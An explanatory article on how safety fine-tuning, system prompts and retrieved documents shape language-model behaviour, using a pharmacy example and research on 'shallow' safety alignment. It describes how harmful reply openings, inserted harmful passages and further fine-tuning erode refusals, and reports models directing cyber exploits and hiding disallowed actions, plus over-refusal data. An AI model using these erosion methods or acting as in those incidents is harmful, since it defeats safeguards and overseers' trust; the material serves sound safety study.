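# How alignment fine-tuning, system prompts and retrieval combine to shape language model behaviour

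## The three places where a deployed model's behaviour is set

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train one to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, which produces a pretrained model, or base model. They then train it further, put instructions in front of each conversation, and often connect it to a search engine or a collection of documents. Three layers determine most of the deployed model's behaviour: the numbers inside the model, the instructions that come before the conversation, and the documents that software fetches to help with the answer.

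### From continuing text to answering questions

A pretrained model processes text as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, not to help anyone. Given the question "How many of these tablets can I take?", a pretrained model may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web, or with a forum reply, which may be right or wrong. Given a dangerous request, it will continue as similar passages did in its training data, some of which came from people willing to help. The model may be able to produce both the correct answer and the proper warning, but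 pretraining has given it no tendency to favour them.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material, supplies that tendency. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, explains that the models can continue any text, but that OpenAI has fine-tuned them on conversations in which they play only the assistant. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this work that makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests or handle them safely.

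A conversation with a deployed model is a list of messages, each with a role that records where it came from. At OpenAI, system messages come from the company, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. The model's own replies have the assistant role. OpenAI (2024) noted that the developer role was formerly called "system", and "system prompt" is still commonly used for any text that a provider or developer places before the conversation. Roles are also ranked, to settle which instruction should prevail in a conflict. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

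Only the application can set the role of each message, but the role does not always show who wrote the text. OpenAI lets developers submit assistant messages that the model never produced, and it describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data.

Before the model processes the messages, software joins them into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark the boundaries. The sequence has to fit the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, OpenAI keeps the newest and most relevant parts and drops the rest. The user may not know which parts were dropped.

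### One distribution

All of this fits in a line:

y ~ π_θ(y | s, u, D)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the system prompt, u for the user's message and D for the retrieved documents. The symbol π_θ is the probability distribution that the weights define over possible responses, and y is one response drawn from it. Since the model works token by token, the probability of a whole response is a product:

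π_θ(y | s, u, D) = ∏ₜ π_θ(yₜ | s, u, D, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, θ, while the system prompt and the retrieved documents change only the input on which the model conditions its output.

The model has no separate channel for rules. A provider's prohibition, a customer's question and a paragraph from a stranger's website all arrive as tokens in the same sequence, and the weights determine how much each affects the output. A system prompt works because fine-tuning has made the model responsive to text in that position. A pretrained model would treat the same words as little more than the opening of a document. The three layers are therefore not independent, and changing the weights θ can alter the effects of the system prompt s and the retrieved text D even when both stay the same.

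The documents D come from a retriever, which in the basic pipeline scores every document in a collection against the user's query and passes the k best to the model. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) write the model's response as r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q). G is the model, q is the query, and i is an instruction such as "use only the following documents", which serves the same purpose as s. The symbol ⊕ is the template that joins the pieces. For their experiments, they split English Wikipedia into 20,464,398 paragraphs and gave the model the top five for each query. Their retriever, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Such scores measure relevance, so a false or harmful page can rank highly.

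In many current systems, the model starts a search by writing a query as a tool call. The program's output comes back as a tool message, and the model runs again on the longer input. This cycle may repeat many times. OpenAI's healthcare configurations are a recent example. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, they appeared in November 2026 and can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations.

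### A question at the pharmacy

Suppose a customer writes to the assistant on a pharmacy chain's website: "I've had eight 500 mg paracetamol tablets since this morning and my head still hurts. Can I take four more?" The customer has already taken 4 grams, the usual daily limit for adults, and four more tablets would bring the total to 6 grams, enough to put the liver at risk.

The chain's system prompt tells the model that it works for the pharmacy, must never approve a dose above the label, and must refer possible overdoses to the duty pharmacist. The prompt includes the pharmacist's number. The retriever returns two web pages, a health service leaflet that states the 4-gram limit and a forum post whose author reports taking 8 grams a day without trouble.

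A good reply says no, states the limit, explains that liver damage can begin before a person feels ill, and gives the pharmacist's phone number. The phone number must have come from s. The limit is in the leaflet and very probably in the weights as well, but the leaflet lets the assistant cite a source, and the pharmacy chain can replace the leaflet when guidance changes. The assistant relies on its weights to add four tablets to eight, to warn the customer at all, and to put the pharmacy's rule above the customer's wish.

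The retriever doesn't mark the forum post as less reliable than the leaflet, and the post may even match the question better, since its author writes the way customers do. The system therefore needs a source-trust rule, which sets whether the model may follow instructions in text from a given source and how far it should believe that text. The chain can write this rule into s, or the model's trainers can build it into θ.

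If only retrieval were removed, the model would probably still give the right limit, but from memory and without a citation. If only the system prompt were removed, a general-purpose assistant would probably still warn the customer, but it would have no pharmacist to offer. If pretrained weights replaced the tuned ones, the system prompt and retrieved text would lose most of their effect. The input would resemble a web page containing some rules, a leaflet and a forum thread, and a likely continuation would be another forum reply.

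OpenAI classes wrong medication doses as execution errors, separate from the harm a model does by following a harmful instruction. Most safety tests pose requests that the model should decline, so they would not detect a wrong dose given by mistake to a worried customer.

### Who controls each layer, and at what price

| | Weights (θ) | System prompt (s) | Retrieved text (D) and its trust rules |
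|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The model's provider; developers, where the provider offers fine-tuning or releases the weights | Provider and developer | Whoever runs the collection; on the open web, anyone who publishes a page |
| How fast | Weeks to months for new training; days to restore an old version | Minutes to hours | At every request |
| Cost | A training run and fresh tests; no extra tokens per request | Tokens on every request | Tokens on every request, plus the search |
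| Persists across conversations | Yes, wherever the model runs | Only where an application sends it again | No |
| Open to inspection | Only through tests of behaviour | Readable, if the owner publishes it | Readable, if the application shows or logs it |

OpenAI's records illustrate that a system prompt can be changed faster than a model's weights. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating its system prompt, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts the written rules up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour, partly because training has to catch up. Withdrawing a model version is quicker than training a new one. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

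Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A system prompt of 2,000 tokens therefore adds 1.6 cents to each request, or $16,000 over a million requests, and two retrieved web pages of 3,000 tokens each add another 4.8 cents. Providers can charge less for cached input, where they reuse their earlier computation on an identical stretch of text. Releasebot lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million input tokens and 5 cents per million cached ones. Caching reduces the price of system prompts more than that of retrieved pages, because a system prompt repeats word for word from one request to the next and retrieved pages mostly do not.

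Developers can overlook that behaviour set only by a system prompt does not carry over when the model moves to another application. Anthropic supplies a system prompt at the start of every conversation on its website and in its mobile apps, but according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, updates to this text do not apply to the API, through which developers build on the model. Anthropic publishes the text, and Lawfare contrasts this with labs that keep theirs private.

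Nobody can read a rule off a model's weights, but a company can publish what it was aiming for. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which was written for use in training its models. Both companies concede a gap between the text and the behaviour. OpenAI gives several reasons besides delay: training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI repeated this admission when the revised Spec came out in October 2026.

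Finished products also contain safeguards that are not in the formula. Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names, Fable and Mythos, which differ in the filters around them. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, queries on some topics went to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Someone who tests only the finished product cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from the weights, the prompt or a filter.

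### Measuring safety

Researchers mostly report three quantities. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a response judged unsafe; some papers call it the attack success rate, even when the request is a plain question. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, and researchers measure it on a separate set of harmless requests.

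The refusal rate and the unsafe-response rate do not add up to one, because a model can answer a harmful request with something vague and useless, which is neither a refusal nor unsafe. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) therefore scores every response twice, once for whether it declines and once for whether it gives usable harmful content. Over-refusal must be measured separately because a model that declined every request would have a perfect unsafe-response rate. Askell and colleagues treat over-refusal as a real drawback, and write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

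A low unsafe-response rate can be misleading. Google's small Gemma-7B model had one when An and colleagues gave it harmful questions along with retrieved documents, but much of its apparent safety came from failing to use the documents at all. When they gave eleven models harmless questions that Wikipedia can answer, Gemma refused 22.2% of them, while each of the others refused less than 5%. Gemma also had the lowest accuracy, at 42.5%.

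Researchers rarely read all the responses when there are thousands to score, so they use a judge, a second language model that labels each response safe or unsafe. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models and labelled the responses with Llama Guard 2, which Meta built for this purpose. To check whether the retrieved documents were themselves unsafe, they added a second judge and required both to agree, because Llama Guard had been trained mainly on responses, not documents.

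Judges make mistakes, and a little algebra shows what the mistakes do. Let p be the true share of unsafe responses, α the share of safe responses that the judge wrongly flags, and β the share of unsafe ones that it misses. The measured rate is then

m = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

When p is small, the second term can be much larger than the first. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels. On harmless prompts, people labelled 45 of 1,435 responses harmful, or 3.1%, while a majority vote of the automated judges flagged 352. With the judges' false positive rate of α = 0.234 and false negative rate of β = 0.422, the formula gives a measured rate of 24.5%, almost eight times the rate from the human labels. Only about 26 of the 352 flags can have been correct.

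Most experiments on the three layers compare two conditions, for instance the same model with and without a system prompt. If the judge errs equally often in both, the measured difference is

m₁ − m₂ = (1 − α − β)(p₁ − p₂)

The errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it, as long as α + β stays below one. On harmful prompts the same judges had α = 0.100 and β = 0.183, so a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as about seven. If a judge guesses at random, the factor is zero and the comparison gives no information. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance when the responses came from deliberate attacks. Responses to plain questions are easier to judge. Accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*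 (2026) found that judges did better on explicit harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and a pharmacy's assistant plausibly belongs in the second group.

The assumption of equal errors can fail because changing the input can change the style of the responses, and therefore the judge's accuracy. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared several judges' labels with reference labels, category by category, before and after rewriting the queries in a disguised form. Disagreement rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category. A sound comparison therefore needs human labels from each condition. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a human annotator labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's labels, and the judge was about equally reliable in all three.

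## What safety fine-tuning changes and where it fails on its own

Safety fine-tuning takes two main forms, which differ in what people have to supply. In supervised fine-tuning they supply good responses. People, or another model, write a response y to each prompt x in a training set (for a harmful prompt, usually a refusal), and training lowers the loss

L(θ) = −∑ₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the written response. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text.

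Preference training asks less of people, who only have to say which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers train a reward model on such comparisons. The reward model gives each response a score r(x, y), and further training adjusts the language model so that its own responses score higher. Pushed too far, this produces odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore penalise distance from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. Training then tries to maximise

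E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses y drawn from π. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart, and β sets the price of moving. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on the pairs of responses without a separate reward model and aims at the same optimum.

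### The odds of refusing

That optimum has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the result, solve this equation for r and put the answer back into the objective, which becomes

β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second can never be positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

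Now sort all possible responses to a harmful request into refusals and everything else. Adding up π* over each group and dividing one sum by the other gives

log-odds*(refuse) = log-odds_ref(refuse) + Δ

Δ = log( E_ref[exp(r/β) | refusal] / E_ref[exp(r/β) | other] )

If all refusals have the same score and all other responses score m points lower, Δ is m/β, which training adds to the reference model's log-odds of refusing. Since the exponential of a finite score is never zero, every response the reference model could give remains possible, though non-refusals become less likely. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) draws on research into how reinforcement learning affects a model's abilities, and also concludes that the capacity to produce harmful content, learned in pretraining, remains after safety training and can reappear.

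Invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the reference model's odds of refusing a certain harmful request are 1 to 9, and the trained term Δ is 6. Training multiplies the odds by e⁶, about 403, which makes them roughly 45 to 1, so the model refuses about 98% of the time. Now suppose the weights stay the same, but something in the context, such as a retrieved document on the same subject, makes compliance a more likely continuation and lowers the reference odds to 1 to 90. With the same trained term, the model refuses about 82% of the time. If the request also differs enough from the training examples that the trained term drops to 3, the refusal rate falls to about 18%.

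The formula is exact only at the optimum, which real training does not reach, and only on inputs that the training covered. On inputs outside the training, Δ is still the gap between the two models' log-odds, but the reward does not determine it. Its size depends on how the weights generalise.

### A few tokens deep

The formula treats a response as a whole, but a model writes one token at a time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) examined where in a response safety-tuned models differ from their pretrained versions. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position in each answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, which means the tuned model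 predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as the pretrained one would.

The tuned models' refusals also usually began the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues then started the pretrained models' responses with such openings and let the models, which had no safety training, continue. The table gives the resulting unsafe-response rates.

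| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Pretraining teaches a model that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, so a refusal in the first five words of a reply accounts for most of the effect of safety training. Training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by making those words likely and changing little else. This leaves the model vulnerable when a reply starts some other way. As researchers began the reply with more tokens of a harmful answer, the tuned models' rate of unsafe responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

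The optimum derived above shows that some of this shallowness is harmless. Once a response has begun, the optimal model weights each possible continuation by π_ref times exp(r/β). After "I cannot help with that", nearly every continuation is a refusal with about the same score, so the reward factor cancels and training has nothing left to change. After a harmful opening the scores do differ, because a reply that breaks off and declines scores better than one that carries on, so a fully trained model would break off. Training seldom gets that far, and Qi and colleagues give a plausible explanation. People who write example responses do not start with harmful advice and then refuse. In RLHF the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces bad openings and so has little chance to learn to recover from them.

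### Two explanations and several repairs

Two later papers trace the pattern to the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, but give conflicting explanations for why it is weak at later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to the pretrained model's tendency to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. A model that is already nearly certain of the next token in a refusal learns little from training on it. The paper shows that if the model gives that token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), for some constant C.

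Lyu and colleagues measured this certainty on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response. In both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, to around 0.5. That is high for prose, where many wordings would do, but far from certain. When ε is 0.5, the bound equals C and rules out nothing, so the theorem identifies a tendency but does not account for its measured size. They call the data a "soft empirical analogue" of their assumption.

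Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, place more emphasis on token position itself. An early token influences everything after it, so the weights behind it receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only its own term. On this account, safety training only partly changes the later part of a response. To find where training is incomplete, they look for base-favoured tokens, to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. These were more numerous in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, 35 against 25 from about the fifteenth token on. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, so they are a rather indirect sign of danger.

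Bach and colleagues also tested an intervention, which provides more persuasive evidence. At each step of generation, they ran the pretrained and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B side by side and lowered the score of each token the pretrained model favoured more than the tuned one did, in proportion to the gap between them. This enlarges the trained term in the earlier formula for those tokens at every position, including the late ones that training had barely affected. When they supplied the first four tokens of a harmful reply, the unsafe-response rate was 47.5% without the adjustment and 0.2% with it. Scores on most other tests moved by only a point or two, but ToxiGen fell from 53.3 to 48.6. Running two models for every reply takes extra computation, so they also built the adjustment into training. They report that this cut the success of attacks by 48–98% across Llama and Qwen models.

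Qi and colleagues had tried a more direct fix, training models on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This made the models more robust to several kinds of attack. But Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could make the rest of the response harmful, even after a long and proper opening. If so, training models to stay safe a few dozen tokens further into a response only moves the weak point. They propose training the model to recover from the worst such insertion, wherever it falls in the response, and report that this makes the model more resistant to these insertions.

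In the newer approach of *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request, commits to a decision and then answers. The difference between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The paper presents this as removing a single point of attack. That claim seems slightly overstated, because in the paper's own test, overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, although training had also made the reply itself harder to redirect.

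### How harmless fine-tuning erodes safety

If safety depends so heavily on a few tokens, further training should be able to undo it quickly, and training on harmful data does. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its unsafe-response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates, with the largest changes at the first few tokens. Providers can screen training data for harmful examples, but it is harder to guard against the weakening of safety that follows training on harmless data, which most developers use.

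In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this erosion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained both models on examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, then tested them on the harmful instructions Qi and colleagues had used. In some runs, they first gave the model 10,000 extra refusal examples. They also compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions. The figures are unsafe-response rates.

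| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, extra refusals first | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, extra refusals first | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Training on 100 examples, seen five times each in batches of 20, updates the weights only 25 times. Extra refusal training beforehand lowered the starting rate to zero but gave little protection against the fine-tuning that followed. In a smaller version with 256 extra refusals, Llama ended up at 85.7%, worse than with none.

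Some of the damage to Llama was general, since its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after the same 100 examples. This suggests the training was rather rough. Qwen is better evidence that safety is especially fragile, because its MMLU score fell by less than five points while its unsafe-response rate rose by 56 points. LoRA looks like an easy remedy at 100 examples but a much weaker one at 5,000, at least for Llama. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so LoRA itself may not account for all of the improvement.

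Data volume probably explains why Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found substantial erosion with LoRA. They used 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or a similar dataset called Dolly, after removing anything related to safety. Across two small models and five random seeds, the models fulfilled a larger share of 440 unsafe requests after fine-tuning in every case. Results varied considerably with the seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the order of the examples. One model trained on Dolly for four passes scored anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, so comparing two safety methods on one run each can easily favour the wrong one. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained versions. If they used those, part of the rise came from the models learning to answer questions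 at all.

The most useful experiment kept the questions but replaced the answers with the model's own. The erosion of safety then nearly disappeared, and after one pass on the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. This is consistent with the mathematics. When responses come from the model's own distribution, the average of ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is zero, so training doesn't push the weights in any consistent direction, whereas new answers do, whatever their subject.

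### Why unrelated training reaches the refusals

Researchers don't agree on why further fine-tuning erodes safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several candidates from recent work, including the concentration of safety in early tokens or in a small set of weights, a tendency of models to revert towards their pretraining, and similarity between the new data and the safety data. Another popular explanation is that a few of the new examples conflict directly with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. The unsafe-response rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so conflict makes erosion worse but isn't necessary for it.

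Their explanation is that the tuned model still recognises a harmful request but no longer acts on it. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into scores for refusal words and compliance words. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher. The model's quick recovery also supports this explanation. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe-response rate back to 0% after the 100-example training, and fifty did so after the 5,000-example training. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut the unsafe-response rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and reading, which would not reveal a rise in over-refusal.

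In the same paper, copying the internal state after the last layer from the safe model into the eroded one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result is more striking but deserves less weight, because it would look much the same wherever in the model the damage lay. Only a rescaling and the final conversion into token scores come after the last layer, so copying the state there copies almost the entire answer.

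Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask why fine-tuning on a task such as arithmetic can weaken safety. A small change Δθ in the weights reduces safety by about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where the matrix F measures how strongly each direction of change affects the safe responses. Only a few directions matter much. In a model with n weights, a random step of length η reduces safety by η²·Tr(F)/2n on average, where Tr(F) is the total sensitivity over all directions. With n in the billions, this reduction is tiny, and fine-tuning on arithmetic would be expected to miss the sensitive directions almost entirely.

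They argue that training follows a curved path. The first step may well avoid the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends later steps towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, the displacement along those directions grows at least as fast as γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the new task and the safety-relevant weights are coupled. The damage to safety grows with the square of the displacement, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen. This would explain why safety seems to fail suddenly, and why methods that only check the direction of the first step don't prevent it. The fourth-power law applies to early training and assumes that the starting model is already optimal on safety. The unsafe-response rates reported by Guo and colleagues had levelled off by 100 examples, too soon for their table to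 show a fourth-power curve.

### Protecting safety during later training

A developer can mix safety examples into the new data. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse this by adding the loss on the safety examples, multiplied by a weight λ, to the loss on the task. The remaining shortfall in safety shrinks as 1/λ, plus terms that depend on how far the added examples differ from the provider's original ones, which developers usually can't see. The cost to the task is at most

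λ·∑ₓ D(x)·KL(μ_safe(x) ‖ μ_task(x))

where D(x) is the share of prompt x in the safety data, the sum covers only prompts that could appear in both sets, and the two μ are the answers that each set calls for. Safety examples are therefore nearly free when the task is writing code, and expensive when the same question needs a refusal in one set and an answer in the other. The experiments support the pattern only loosely, because they measured losses and not unsafe responses, and a general instruction set stood in for the safety data.

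The alternative is to hold a few important tokens in place. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the tuned and pretrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on harmful questions and picked out the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising the scores of these tokens throughout a reply cut the unsafe-response rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Banning the 50 tokens increased the rate only to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on this small set, but the results suggest that the tokens are enough to produce a refusal and often not necessary for a safe response. Pushing a model towards "I cannot" at every step would presumably also make it refuse many harmless questions.

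Their training method, PACT, penalises the model for departing from the original model's confidence in the safety tokens and leaves the rest of the vocabulary free to adapt to the task. They tested it on four models and three tasks, with harmful examples making up 0 to 10% of the training data. Unsafe-response rates were between 5.75% and 9.27% on one set of harmful prompts, StrongReject, and between 13.5% and 29.5% on another, HarmBench. Task accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Other methods protect safety through the prompt template used during fine-tuning.

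### Inputs that training did not cover

Even when nobody fine-tunes the model again, the trained term may be small on unfamiliar inputs. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling those in one of its safety tests. Misbehaviour on that test fell, but separate automated audits showed no improvement. The company called such training risky because it stops the test from detecting a problem without doing much to remove the problem. Training on documents about the principles in Claude's constitution, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, carried over better to situations unlike the training material.

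The most capable models still misbehave after alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. The update describes the plans of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. The team wants better tools partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, which suggests that Anthropic cannot yet predict this reliably. These incidents are relevant because the erosion experiments above used models of at most nine billion weights, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for the largest models. However, the incidents do not by themselves show that training failed to generalise.

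### Rules for a single deployment

Better training would still not give the pharmacy chain its own rules. The weights define one distribution of responses for each input. Suppose the chain and a hospital use the same model, and both send it the same question about exceeding the labelled dose of paracetamol, with no system prompt and no documents. The chain wants every such question referred to the duty pharmacist, while the hospital wants its doctors to get a direct answer. If the model refers the question with probability p, it follows the chain's rule in a share p of cases and the hospital's in a share 1 − p. Training can raise one share only by lowering the other, because nothing in the input shows which organisation is asking.

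The chain could fine-tune its own copy of the model, but it would then take on the risk of erosion, which Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers don't know about. It would also have to train the model again whenever the pharmacist's telephone number changed. If each branch has its own pharmacist, even a private copy isn't enough, because the input still has to specify which branch the customer is using. Training can instead teach the model to follow an operator's reasonable rules in general, and the operator then has to state those rules in the input.

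## What a system prompt can do on its own

A system prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, so it can only bring out behaviour that the weights already support. It can supply a missing fact, such as the duty pharmacist's phone number, because the model can already copy a number from its input into a reply. It can't supply a missing ability, so a rule about the daily limit will not protect the customer if the model cannot work out that twelve 500 mg tablets make 6 grams.

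Bayes' rule shows how a prompt changes the odds of a refusal:

log-odds(refuse | s, u) = log-odds(refuse | u) + log( P(s | u, refuse) / P(s | u, other) )

These terms come from the probabilities the model gives to whole sequences of prompt, request and response. The first term on the right averages over every prompt that might have come before the request. The second is positive if text like s precedes refusals of such requests more often than it precedes other replies. For a pretrained model, "more often" means more often in the text it learned from. After fine-tuning, the formula still holds, but the second term also reflects whatever fine-tuning taught the model about system prompts. The weights support behaviours to different degrees, so a prompt may multiply the odds of a rare behaviour many times over and still leave it unlikely.

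### Prompting a pretrained model

The purest test of a prompt uses a model that has had no assistant training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, gave pretrained models a system prompt followed by three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in all. The example replies engaged with the question, listed points and ended with a short summary. One answered a question about torturing a friend by explaining the ethical problem and suggesting something better. ChatGPT then rated the safety of the models' responses to 200 harmful or provocative requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

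Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 for safety with only a template marking where the answer should start, 1.97 with plainly written examples, and 4.29 with the full prompt. Using eight examples raised its safety score to 4.97, compared with 5.00 for Meta's safety-tuned version, but lowered its helpfulness score from 4.22 to 4.08. Mistral-7B scored 4.92 for safety with three examples, higher than its tuned counterpart's 4.75. The models also scored well for helpfulness on 800 ordinary instructions, so they were not simply refusing everything.

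The larger Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 with only one example, which was about renewable energy. It could evidently decline harmful requests without a refusal among its examples, though the system prompt did mention declining. The system prompt's contribution is hard to isolate because the full prompt added it and restyled the examples at the same time.

Lin and colleagues attribute the result to how little fine-tuning changes. When they compared Llama-2-7B's tuned and pretrained versions token by token, the token the tuned model produced was also the pretrained model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and among its three most likely at 92.2%. Qi and colleagues' later experiments with refusal openings support this explanation. The model continues the prompt as if it were the opening of a document in which a careful assistant answers questions.

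But an average score can hide many failures. If every response scored either 1 or 5, an average of 4.29 would mean about 18% were unsafe. Lin and colleagues advise against always replacing fine-tuning with prompts, and mention coding as a task that may still need fine-tuning.

### Prompting compared with safety training

An experiment for CS 2881r, Boaz Barak's Harvard course on AI alignment and safety, compared prompting with safety fine-tuning. It used two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These were DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which had little safety-specific training, and RealSafe-R1-8B, which had a good deal. The experimenter wrote a minimal prompt of a few sentences, a list of eight principles, and thirty lines of rules, then ran each model under eight conditions, covering every combination of the three and no system prompt.

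The requests came from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Each of the three runs used a fresh sample of 150 harmless requests that look borderline, 50 harder harmless ones and 200 toxic ones, plus 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Every prompt greatly increased the first model's refusals of toxic requests. The better prompts brought its refusal rate within 5% of RealSafe's, with about half as much over-refusal on the hard harmless requests and a fifth to a tenth as much on the borderline ones. Adding prompts to RealSafe changed its over-refusal much less.

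Prompting did better here, but against a weak baseline. RealSafe refused 98–100% of the hard harmless requests, so a model with half as much over-refusal still refused about half of them. With 50 such requests in a run, the standard error at that rate is about seven percentage points. The two models also had different foundations, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama-3.1, so safety training may not account for the whole difference. The result suggests that a good prompt can do better than safety training that has made a model refuse too much. The MMLU-Pro scores are weak evidence about lost ability, because the DeepSeek model often reached its token limit before answering.

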